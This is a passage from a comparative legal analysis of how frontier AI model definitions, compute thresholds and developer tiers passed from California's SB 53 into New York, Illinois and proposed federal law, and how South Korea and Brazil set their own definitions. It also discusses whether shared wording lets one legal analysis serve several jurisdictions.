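| A model distilled from a frontier model for $20 million, with about 1.4 × 10^25 operations | frontier model | not a frontier model |
| A weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for about $280 million | frontier model | probably not a frontier model |
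| A start-up with no revenue that has spent $1 billion training frontier models | large developer, with the full duties | frontier developer, with lighter duties |

The law became narrower in most respects, but the first case shows one way it became broader. Without a cost test, a developer can no longer fall outside the law just because computing has become cheaper.

The loss of the distillation rule matters more. The amended text counts computing used for changes that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". A company that trains a new, smaller model on a larger model's answers has not changed the larger model, so only the smaller model's own training would normally count. The smaller model could have much of the larger one's ability and still be far below the threshold.

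Some commentary mixes the two versions. A National Law Review article describes the oversight office that the amendment created in New York's Department of Financial Services, but also includes the distillation clause that the amendment removed.

New York also has two limits that SB 53 lacks. One is that the amended act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. It covers a San Francisco company whose chatbot New Yorkers can use, but not a company that trains a model in Texas and lets only its Texas staff use it. The act would also apply to a model that a company developed in Manhattan and released only abroad, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, is too narrow when it describes the law as applying to developers who make their models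 available in New York. The briefing usefully adds that companies that only use, host or build applications on someone else's model are not frontier developers.

The second limit exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York, to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing to researchers. A university in Massachusetts would not qualify, even if it did the same research and its model ran partly in New York. This makes little practical difference for now, because few universities could pay for 10^26 operations.

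### Why New York changed its definitions

Hochul signed the first act only after legislators agreed to amend it. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the changes came from a negotiated framework described in her approval memorandum. At the signing, she said the law built on California's and gave the leading technology states a common benchmark.

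Technology companies had long complained about having to follow different rules in different states. The amendment partly addressed this complaint, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* noted that the change might ease compliance for large frontier developers.

The other pressure came from the Trump administration, which wanted federal law to override state AI laws (preemption). Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, quotes the president's November 2025 declaration that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" and not "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". He issued an executive order in December, the same month Hochul signed the first act.

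California's wording probably became more attractive to New York because two laws are harder to call a patchwork if they cover the same models. This is an inference from the timing and from Hochul's emphasis on a common benchmark. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, argues that preemption will need a bipartisan compromise in Congress. New York therefore had time, and some reason, to show that states could agree among themselves.

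Cybersecurity Law Report expected New York and California to have "largely converged" once the amendment passed. Pozza, Scott and White, of the law firm Wiley, agreed that some key definitions now matched but called New York's law "another unique state standard", in tension with the administration's policy. They noted that New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days. Both descriptions are fair, because New York adopted California's rules on who has duties but kept some of its own rules on what those duties are.

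### Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which became Public Act 104-0538. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the law as "modeled after similar laws in California and New York". This is better evidence of its origins than historians have for SB 53's definition, because it comes from a party caucus in the chamber where the bill began.

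The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, keeps all three parts of California's definition of a foundation model, including the phrase "distinctive tasks". It also keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, although the legislature's web page shows it as "1026" because the superscript is missing.

The definition uses California's word "adaptable", whereas Representative Didech's Illinois amendment of March 2025 had "can be adapted to", so it did not come directly from that amendment. If California's drafters took the European phrases from the amendment, the wording went from Illinois to California and then returned to Illinois with slight changes.

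Illinois made two changes to the definitions around it:

- The act does not define "artificial intelligence model". It defines "artificial intelligence" by reference to the Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, an Illinois law about digital copies of people's voices and appearance, and leaves "model" to its ordinary meaning.
- It simplifies "frontier developer" to a person who "trains, or initiates the training of," a frontier model using enough computing power. California's words "intends to use" are gone.

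The first change could help in a dispute over whether several models in one product count together, because Illinois does not describe a model as a system, but it otherwise gives a court little guidance. The second makes the definition easier to read but less clear about training runs in progress. A developer that has used 10^25 of a planned 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer in California. It very likely is one in Illinois too, since it has initiated the training, but the Illinois text no longer mentions planned operations.

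Illinois's definitions could have come from either California or New York, but other passages suggest that its drafters worked from both laws. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe how it "approaches" a list of safety topics, while New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Illinois uses "approaches" and omits "in detail", as California does.

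Illinois's section on disclosure statements, by contrast, comes from New York. It prohibits a large frontier developer from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of ownership and contact details, a requirement SB 53 does not have. New York requires developers to pay an "assessment" toward the cost of administering the law. Illinois changed this to a "fee", but an earlier print of SB 315 by the Illinois General Assembly still penalises anyone who fails to pay "any assessment". Both states' texts penalise operating a "large frontier model" without a filing, but neither defines that term. Both set civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

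The Illinois act's main new duty, starting in 2028, is an annual audit of large frontier developers' compliance by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the act as the first US law to require such an audit. The act also encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report safety incidents involving foundation models below the compute threshold. This is one of the few provisions in any of these laws where the definition of a foundation model has a role separate from the definition of a frontier model.

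The Illinois act also addresses the patchwork problem within the state. It gives the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models, so Chicago cannot write its own rules for them. Federal legislators wanted similar control over state regulation, including that of Illinois.

### The bills that Illinois did not choose

Several other Illinois bills used California's text. Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced SB 3312, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 3 February 2026. It has the same title as the enacted law but copied more of SB 53's structure, including a public computing cluster called ILCompute, after California's CalCompute, and review of the definitions by a state department, which would recommend updates.

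Two bills in the Illinois General Assembly, one of them a House bill that also dealt with chatbots, repeat California's finding that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future. New York left that finding out of its amendment, so whoever drafted the Illinois findings was using California's text, or a copy of it, rather than New York's.

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, made one improvement to California's wording by defining an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based component of a system", where California has only "system". The added words restore the distinction between a model and the product built around it. The bill would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers.

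Illinois enacted SB 315 instead of these bills, and any that have not passed will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

### The FRONTIER Act

California's wording reached Congress in July 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They had taken its frontier-model provisions from a much broader bill, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), which they released as a discussion draft in June.

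The bill's definition of a foundation model has California's three parts, including "distinctive tasks", and adds that the model must be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". The addition is probably meant to tie the bill to Congress's power to regulate commerce between the states, the usual constitutional basis for a law like this. The requirement would exclude few models of this size.

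The threshold is again 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Trahan's copy of the bill misprints this as "10✖26", which would equal 260, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the correct figure.

The sponsors changed the surrounding definitions more. Their June draft had defined an AI model by its set of parameters, which is close to how engineers use the word. The July bill instead defines "artificial intelligence model" by reference to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which defines artificial intelligence but has no separate definition of a model.

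| Law or bill | "AI model" | Foundation-model test | Compute and cost | Later training | Large developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, 2025 | an "engineered or machine-based system" | three parts, with "distinctive tasks" | over 10^26 operations | counts toward the total | over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | an information system or part of one | none | over 10^26 and over $100 million; distilled models over $5 million | only "the final training run" counts toward cost | over $100 million spent on training frontier models |
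| New York RAISE Act, amended | same as California | same as California | same as California | same as California | same as California |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | not defined | same as California | same as California | same as California | same as California |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (not enacted) | refers to a 2020 federal statute | California's three parts, plus use in interstate or foreign commerce | same as California | counts, with "substantial" for California's "material" modifications | over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |

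The federal bill's financial test combines revenue with spending on AI development, so it would classify some companies differently from the state laws. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $300 million on AI over three years is a large frontier developer in all three states, but would not be one under the federal bill. A young company with total revenue of $60 million and AI spending of $2 billion over three years would be large under the federal bill but not under the state laws. This partly addresses the complaint that California's test misses well-funded start-ups, though a start-up with no sales would still be in the lowest tier. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would be in a further tier, and would have to let a federally licensed organisation assess how well they control catastrophic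 risk.

The FRONTIER Act also widens California's definition of catastrophic risk by adding "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons that a model might help someone develop. This would cover most cases where criminals direct a cyberattack themselves with a model's help, which SB 53 leaves out. The bill also replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available", so the test depends on what people can find elsewhere rather than on how skilled the help is.

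The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders restricting a dangerous frontier model. An order would normally also cover distilled models, meaning those trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, if someone bound by the order trained them after it was issued. Being covered by an order would not make a distilled model a frontier model, so its developer's ordinary duties would not change.

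An official at the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it. The official would have to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", even though improvement in algorithms is the main reason given for lowering the threshold. If a model trained with 10^25 operations became dangerous, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

The audit provisions in the June federal draft most closely match those in Illinois's SB 315. Both texts require auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience with people who have "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models", and both prohibit the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 before the June draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The federal drafters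 could therefore have copied the Illinois bill, or both could have drawn on an older draft.

### Preemption and the fate of the federal bills

The FRONTIER Act would have overridden the laws whose definitions it borrowed. According to the summary from Trahan's office, the bill would prohibit states from imposing new frontier AI obligations on developers for catastrophic risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this prohibition is "aimed at". States could still enforce general laws and regulate how people use AI.

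Aligning the state laws weakened the argument that states were creating a patchwork, but it may also have had an effect that New York did not intend, because it gave Congress a ready-made definition that matched the coverage of all three laws. A federal bill with its own definition might have left some models under state law and others under both state and federal law. With California's definition, Congress could replace the state duties for nearly the same set of models.

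The FRONTIER Act's sponsors presented this as an advantage. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, promises a uniform national standard "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations". Illinois's leaders were proud that their state had acted itself. When he signed SB 315, Pritzker said the alternative was to "allow a handful of actors to evade accountability", the Daily Herald reported. House Speaker Emanuel Chris Welch said the law would keep Illinois from becoming "a 21st century Wild West", according to his office's *Welch, House Democrats Deliver Nation-Leading AI Accountability Law*.

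People who wanted federal rules and people who did not had both criticised the sponsors' June draft, which would have preempted state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, advised Congress not to pass it in that form but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". It described the draft as a true compromise, and therefore one that everyone hated. None of these objections concerned the three-part definition of a foundation model.

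The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, the chair of the House Energy Committee said the bill would no longer advance, according to Faisal (*Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan have since released a revised outline, which would require outside evaluations of frontier developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue. Three other House members released an outline of a rival SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Neither proposal had reached a floor vote by late November.

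The narrower *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) revives the title of the 2023 bill that adapted the definition in Biden's order. Introduced in March, it has not become law either. All these bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and anyone who reintroduces the FRONTIER Act will have to decide again whether to keep California's wording and whether to override California's law.

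## Borrowing by countries outside the United States and the European Union

Lawmakers outside the United States and the European Union have borrowed much less than American states have, and most have used neither the EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model nor the American threshold of 10^26 operations. American states could copy California's definition word for word because they share its language and legal tradition.

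The broadest evidence comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026), which examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Australia, Brazil, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. It defines an "AI middle-power" as a jurisdiction that matters as a market or rule-maker but has no developer at the frontier, and it uses SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations to define the frontier.

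### The study of twenty jurisdictions

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites for laws, guidance, strategies and bills. They accepted only authoritative texts and left out defence, court rulings and companies' voluntary commitments. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The researchers chose jurisdictions partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, so the results do not represent the world as a whole.

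A text counted as having a definition only if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised subclass, such as foundation models or generative AI. A definition of AI in general did not count. The researchers then checked each definition for six features:

- large scale, in parameters or training compute;
- ability to perform a variety of tasks;
- training on vast amounts of unlabelled data;
- use as a foundation for other AI systems;
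- advanced performance;
- potential for high impact, because of the technology's reach and risks.

Of the 101 texts in the study, 42 contained a total of 52 definitions. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one, while Peru, South Africa and Switzerland had none. Fifteen of the seventeen rely on a written description of the technology, a list of the kinds of content it produces, or both. Only the EU and South Korea also use a compute threshold and let an authority designate models.

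Only five of the twenty binding texts had a definition: the EU's AI Act, South Korea's act and its decree, an Australian online safety standard, and a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts.

The EU was the only jurisdiction whose definitions together included all six features, partly because Schwab and colleagues drew their list of features from the AI Act and other international texts. They acknowledge that this favours the EU. Eighteen of the 52 definitions had none of the features because they define generative AI by what it produces.

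The study compares features rather than phrases, so it cannot show that one country copied another, but it can more easily rule copying out. Canada, Nigeria and Taiwan each have a single definition with none of the six features, so they cannot have copied much of the EU's definition. Schwab and colleagues also found that no jurisdiction outside the EU had adopted the category of general-purpose AI models by name. Countries that followed the AI Act mostly adopted its separate category of high-risk systems, which depends on how people use a system.

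### South Korea's use of 10^26

South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, imposes safety duties on companies whose AI took a large amount of computation to train. The act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 floating-point operations. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026), and the act and decree took effect the next day.

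Unlike most American drafters, the Korean government has said where it looked when setting its compute threshold. *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Ministry of Science and ICT press release of 12 November 2025, explains that the ministry chose the threshold "considering overseas regulatory trends" and gives the American figure of 10^26 as an example. A note compares the EU's 10^25 with the 10^26 in California's SB 53.

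The ministry is unlikely to have first found the number in SB 53, because it presented a draft decree on 8 September, three weeks before California enacted the law. Asia Business Daily reported that month that the 10^26 standard reflected "the U.S. national security memorandum". This could mean a memorandum that President Biden issued in October 2024 or, loosely, Executive Order 14110, which had made the figure prominent a year earlier. The ministry might also have known the number from SB 1047 or from drafts of SB 53. By November, SB 53 was the more useful precedent to cite, because California had enacted it and President Trump had revoked Biden's order.

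The ministry described its approach as promoting the industry rather than regulating it, with only "the minimum necessary requirements". The higher American threshold fits that aim better than the EU's. By the estimates that Schwab and colleagues used, no developer based in South Korea had trained a general-purpose model with 10^26 operations by the end of July 2026. At that point the threshold could affect only foreign developers, or a Korean company that modified a foreign model.

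*Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), by BSA, a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, comments on a further set of rules on how companies must carry out the safety duties. According to BSA, the duties apply under the decree only if the AI meets the compute condition, uses state-of-the-art technology, and risks a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights.

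| Element of the Korean rule | Closest other text | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Executive Order 14110; SB 1047; SB 53 | the number, which the ministry linked to the US |
| "cumulative" computation, in floating-point operations | the AI Act's compute threshold | the method of measurement, and perhaps the word |
| state-of-the-art technology | none with matching wording | at most, the idea of a technological frontier |
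| risk to life, physical safety and rights | the Korean act's own definition of "high-impact" AI | wording |
| exclusion of AI used only for defence or national security | the AI Act | the idea; the ministry cites the EU |

The risk condition appears to have been drafted domestically. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation of the act, uses "human life, physical safety, and basic human rights" in the part on high-impact AI, a category that covers uses such as assessing students. Biden's order also combined size with risk, but it referred to risks to national security, the economy and public health.

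The order and SB 53 count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, but South Korea did not copy this. It also did not adopt California's definition of a foundation model, and none of its definitions in the study mentions a variety of tasks. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a specialised model that only designs proteins. In California, the company could argue that it never designed the model for general output. That argument would be irrelevant in South Korea, where the company would have to show that the model was not state of the art or did not pose a broad and serious risk.

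Summaries of South Korea's AI rules often omit the conditions that apply in addition to the compute threshold. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes any system trained with at least 10^26 operations as "high-performance AI" subject to safety duties. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* is more accurate because it mentions "additional risk-based criteria".

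#### Who counts the computation, and what they count

The further rules, which were still a draft when BSA commented in August 2026, count "all" computation related to training, including fine-tuning and the preparation of data. SB 53 expressly counts fine-tuning but does not mention preparing data. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 1.5 × 10^25 to filter the training data would have a Korean total of:

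9 × 10^25 + 1.5 × 10^25 = 1.05 × 10^26 operations

That is above the threshold, but in California the developer could argue that only the first figure counts. The Korean draft also lets a developer leave out computation that did not materially improve the AI's performance. BSA objects that the draft does not explain what a material contribution is.

The draft closes a gap in SB 53, which seems to leave nobody with duties when an unrelated company's fine-tuning takes a model above the threshold. It gives all the duties to the company that did the fine-tuning, as long as the change was substantial. BSA objects that this company would have to assess risks from the original training, about which it may know very little, while the original developer would have no safety duties. The objection is reasonable, but leaving nobody with duties, as SB 53 seems to do, is worse for safety.

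BSA also points out that neither the act nor the draft makes clear whether the duties concern models or systems. The threshold measures the computation used in training, which suits a model. If the duties concern systems, a company that combines several models in one product has to know whether to add up their training computation, as under New York's first RAISE Act.

In March 2026 the ministry set up a working group on improving the act. BSA, which takes part in the group, expects it to consider whether the compute threshold is still appropriate. The government can revise the threshold without a new act of the National Assembly because it is set in a decree.

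### Brazil's bill 2338/2023

In 2022, a commission of legal experts drafted the text on which Brazil's AI bill is based. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the bill in May 2023. The Senate passed a revised version on 10 December 2024 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023) and sent it to the lower house, where it was still pending at the end of July 2026.

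*Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), in its original form, regulates "general-purpose artificial intelligence systems" without defining them. It requires their providers to state the intended purposes when they assess a system's level of risk. The bill predates both the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023 and the final AI Act, so its drafters cannot have copied either. The Council of the EU had used the term "general purpose AI systems" in its December 2022 version of the Act, and earlier drafts were in circulation while the Brazilian experts were working. The experts may have taken the term from these texts, but the shared term alone is weak evidence of copying.

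The requirement suits general-purpose systems poorly because the bill's high-risk category is a list of uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and these systems have no single use. A company that offered a chatbot for writing and translation could leave recruitment off its list of intended purposes, even if employers were likely to use the chatbot to sort job applications. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act had a similar problem because it also relied on intended purpose.

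The evidence of borrowing is much better for the bill's definition of an AI system. *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a set of slides from the Câmara dos Deputados, Brazil's lower house, gives the Senate's revised version.

| Brazilian text | Wording | Closest other text |
|---|---|---|
| Bill as introduced, 2023 | "infer how to achieve a given set of objectives" | Council's draft AI Act, December 2022: "infers how to achieve a given set of objectives" |
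| Senate's version, 2024 | "para objetivos explícitos ou implícitos, infere" (for explicit or implicit objectives, infers) | OECD, 2023, and AI Act, 2024: "for explicit or implicit objectives, infers" |

The Senate's version also lists a system's outputs in the same order as the OECD and the AI Act: predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The senators evidently updated the definition to match newer international wording. They could have taken that wording from either text, because the EU had adapted its definition from the OECD's.

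The two Brazilian definitions of general-purpose AI, or a subclass of it, that Schwab and colleagues recorded resemble EU law mainly in their ideas. Between them, they mention a variety of tasks, training on vast data and use as a foundation for other systems, all of which have counterparts in the EU's definition. But at least one describes a system, and neither describes a model. A duty attached to a system can fall on a company that builds a product with someone else's model, whereas the EU's duties for general-purpose models fall on the model's provider. Neither Brazilian definition mentions large scale, and Brazil has no compute threshold for these systems.

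A Chilean expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government's revised text of Chile's bill was closely modelled on the AI Act. However, the drafters do not seem to have taken the Act's full definition of a general-purpose AI model. The one Chilean definition in the study has only one of the six features, the ability to perform a variety of tasks.

### Comparing definitions in translation

Small oddities of wording, such as "distinctive tasks", were part of the evidence linking American laws to the European Parliament's text. A translator may remove such oddities or introduce new ones. In AGORA's English copy of the Brazilian bill, for example, AI systems use "knowledge logic and representation". This is probably a garbled version of "logic and knowledge representation", a standard phrase in computer science, so it is not evidence of the Brazilian drafters' sources.

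Even official translations vary. The heading of Article 8 of South Korea's amended act is "Functions of the Council" in one English version, published under the name of the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), and "Functions of the Committee" in another, which includes the Korean text alongside. The act's full title also has several English forms, ending in "Establishment of Trust", "Creation of a Trust Base" or "Establishment of a Trust-Based System". Someone comparing these versions word by word would find differences that do not exist in the Korean.

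Schwab and colleagues had no one who read Korean well, so they used AI-assisted translation for the Korean texts. They checked it by translating the English back into Korean, and asked experts to settle any differences. Back-translation is good for catching errors of meaning, and their six features depend on meaning. It is less useful for tracing exact words, because "council" and "committee" can both translate back into the same Korean word.

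Borrowing from the AI Act is easier to study in Brazil than in South Korea. Portuguese, unlike Korean, is an official language of the EU, so the Act has an authentic Portuguese text that a researcher can compare directly with the Brazilian bill.

Translations usually keep a threshold's number but may change its unit. In the English version of the Korean ministry's press release, the body gives the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", although the attachment correctly gives a total. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* makes the same mistake. That speed is a million times the capacity at which Biden's order required owners to report a computing cluster. The mistake probably comes from confusing "FLOPS", which engineers use for operations per second, with "FLOPs", which can mean a number of operations.

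## Whether shared wording lets one legal analysis serve several jurisdictions

Legal interoperability is the extent to which a company can use a classification or compliance step made under one law to comply with another. If two laws define a frontier model in the same words, a company may be able to do the legal work only once. This is mostly true in California, New York and Illinois for a company that trains its own models, but much less so when one company modifies another's model. American and European laws differ enough that a company can reuse the facts it has gathered but must reach separate legal conclusions.

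### What a company can reuse

Shared wording first reduces the work of scoping, or deciding which laws apply to which models. Suppose a company trained a general chatbot model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earned $2 billion last year. It would be a large frontier developer in all three states, and its lawyers could show this with one set of compute records and one set of accounts.

A developer can also use one system card to meet the transparency reporting requirements of California, New York and Illinois. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The amended RAISE Act, in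 the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lists the same seven items in the same order, and so does the Illinois act. All three states accept a report that is part of a larger document, such as a system card. Illinois adds only that large frontier developers must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

Reusing a safety framework carries more risk, because each of the three states requires a large frontier developer to comply with the framework that the developer publishes. A company that uses the same framework in all three states and skips a test it promised to run violates all three laws.

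California, New York and Illinois also define a "critical safety incident" identically, so a company can decide once whether an event qualifies. It still has to report the event to four offices, because Illinois requires reports to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general. The deadlines also differ, with California allowing 15 days and the other two states 72 hours.

Some commentators describe the three state laws as a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework". By contrast, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway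 and colleagues, 2026) says the Illinois act adds to "an emerging patchwork".

A company that operates in every state can follow the strictest rule in all of them, even if each state words its law differently, so Davis Wright Tremaine's argument does not depend much on shared definitions. Shared wording mainly makes it easier to work out which rule is strictest.

The remaining benefit would be shared precedent, which is the weakest part of the case for interoperability. If a California court decided what "designed for generality of output" means, a New York court could follow that interpretation, and companies would have one answer for both states.

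### The presumption about borrowed statutes

When a legislature copies a statute from another jurisdiction, American courts presume that it also adopts the interpretation that courts there have already settled. Chief Justice John Marshall applied this presumption in *Cathcart v. Robinson* (1831) to an English statute on fraudulent transfers of property. He treated English courts' interpretation of it from before American independence as an "integral part" of the statute. He held that later English decisions deserved respect but did not bind American courts.

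Courts can set the presumption aside. In *Shannon v. United States* (1994), a defendant argued that Congress had modelled its insanity-defence law on the District of Columbia's, and so had also adopted the District's practice of telling juries what happens to someone found not guilty by reason of insanity. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because Congress had departed from the District's law in significant ways.

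The presumption is of little use in interpreting the definitions of AI models. The European Parliament's 2023 text and SB 1047 never became law, and President Trump revoked Biden's order before any court had interpreted its compute threshold. The enacted definition closest to the Parliament's is the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, but a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice on whether a model "displays significant generality" would not decide whether a developer had "designed" it for general output.

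New York copied an enacted law, California's SB 53, but Governor Hochul signed the chapter amendment less than three months after SB 53 took effect, when California's courts had not yet settled how to interpret it. Later California rulings could persuade a New York judge, but they would not be covered by the presumption that a legislature copying a law also adopts its settled interpretation.

The frontier AI laws have no provision stating that courts in different jurisdictions should read them alike. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and other commercial dealings that American states have adopted with variations, lists uniformity among the states as one of its purposes, and judges who apply it regularly look at decisions from other states.

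Courts may also take a long time to set precedents. In New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties, and neither act lets private parties sue over violations. Agencies will probably have to interpret the definitions before courts do, and they might disagree with one another. New York's new AI office can adopt rules to implement the state's act, but a rule explaining "distinctive tasks" would have no force in California.

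New York and Illinois have copied wording from California's SB 53, but California has not yet settled which companies the law covers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, includes "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the choices the state faces as it begins to implement SB 53.

### The dispute over legal transplants

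Comparative lawyers have argued for decades about what happens to a rule when another country copies it. Alan Watson, a Scottish legal historian, argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that borrowing is the main source of legal change and that rules move easily between very different societies. Pierre Legrand replied in *The Impossibility of "Legal Transplants"* (1997) that a rule consists of words and the meaning a legal culture gives them. In his view, a country that copies a rule takes only a "meaningless form of words", which its own legal culture then interprets.

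In *Legal Irritants* (1998), the German legal sociologist Gunther Teubner argued that a borrowed rule acts as an "irritant" in the legal system that receives it. It sets off unplanned changes, so an attempt to unify the law can produce new differences. He studied the duty of good faith, which an EU directive on consumer contracts had brought into British law from continental Europe.

Watson's account fits the spread of the Parliament's definition, which reached California within about two years. But Watson was explaining how rules spread, and a company also needs to know whether the interpretation of those rules spreads with them. Legrand's objection is stronger on this point, because California copied the Parliament's phrases without the recitals that explained them. The objection is weaker between American states, whose judges share a language, a legal tradition and many methods of interpretation.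 Teubner's theory best fits the cases below where California, New York and Illinois started from the same text but added different companion terms.

### Formal links to federal law

A legislature can also create interoperability directly, by providing that compliance with another law counts as compliance with its own. SB 53 does this in two places, both for federal law.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. If a federal law or regulation has adopted a definition, the recommendations "shall align" with it as far as this is consistent with the purposes of SB 53.

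This duty does not cover the term "foundation model", so the European phrases fall outside the required review. The first review also has no federal definition to follow yet, because Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. If Congress did enact that bill, California would have to consider aligning with a definition that Congress had largely copied from California. The department would have more to consider in the bill's test for large developers, which differs from California's.

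The other link concerns incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the federal rule then meets California's reporting requirements by complying with it, and breaks California law if it does not. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops being equivalent.

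New York copied this arrangement but requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal incident report when they file it. Illinois went further. The "Interoperability" section of its engrossed bill, the version that one chamber had passed, let developers satisfy the whole act by complying with a federal rule, provided that the rule addressed catastrophic risk in equivalent ways and required independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

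| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of definitions | every year, first due by 1 January 2027 | possible updates in a yearly report from 2028 | possible updates in a yearly report from 2029 |
| Duty to align with federal definitions | yes, where consistent with the act | none | none |
| Federal rules that can count | incident reporting | incident reporting, with copies to the state | incident reporting, risk management and audits together |
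| What the developer is excused from | the state's incident-reporting rules | the state's incident-reporting duty | the whole act, as far as the federal rule is met |

A federal rule could therefore qualify in one state but not in another. If Congress required incident reports within seven days, California could accept the rule as stricter than its own 15-day limit. New York and Illinois would have good reason to reject it, because they allow only 72 hours.

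None of these clauses lets compliance in one state count in another. A developer cannot meet Illinois's reporting requirement by reporting to New York, even though both states set the same deadline and define the incident in the same words.

The states' definitions can also diverge. New York and Illinois copied California's text instead of incorporating it by reference, so amending California's definition does not change theirs. If the 2027 review led California to raise its threshold to 10^27 operations, a model trained with 3 × 10^26 would no longer be covered there but would still be covered in the other two states. The duties under California's law may change as well. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" on 18 November.

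Illinois bill SB 3444, as introduced, would have let a developer comply by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. This would have done more to make American and European rules work together than any shared wording. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which recognises only federal rules.

### Three firms under four laws

The limits of shared wording are easiest to see in particular cases. Assume that three unrelated firms offer general-purpose language models in the EU and all three states in 2027, when every one of these laws will be in force:

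- Firm A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and releases it under an open-source licence.
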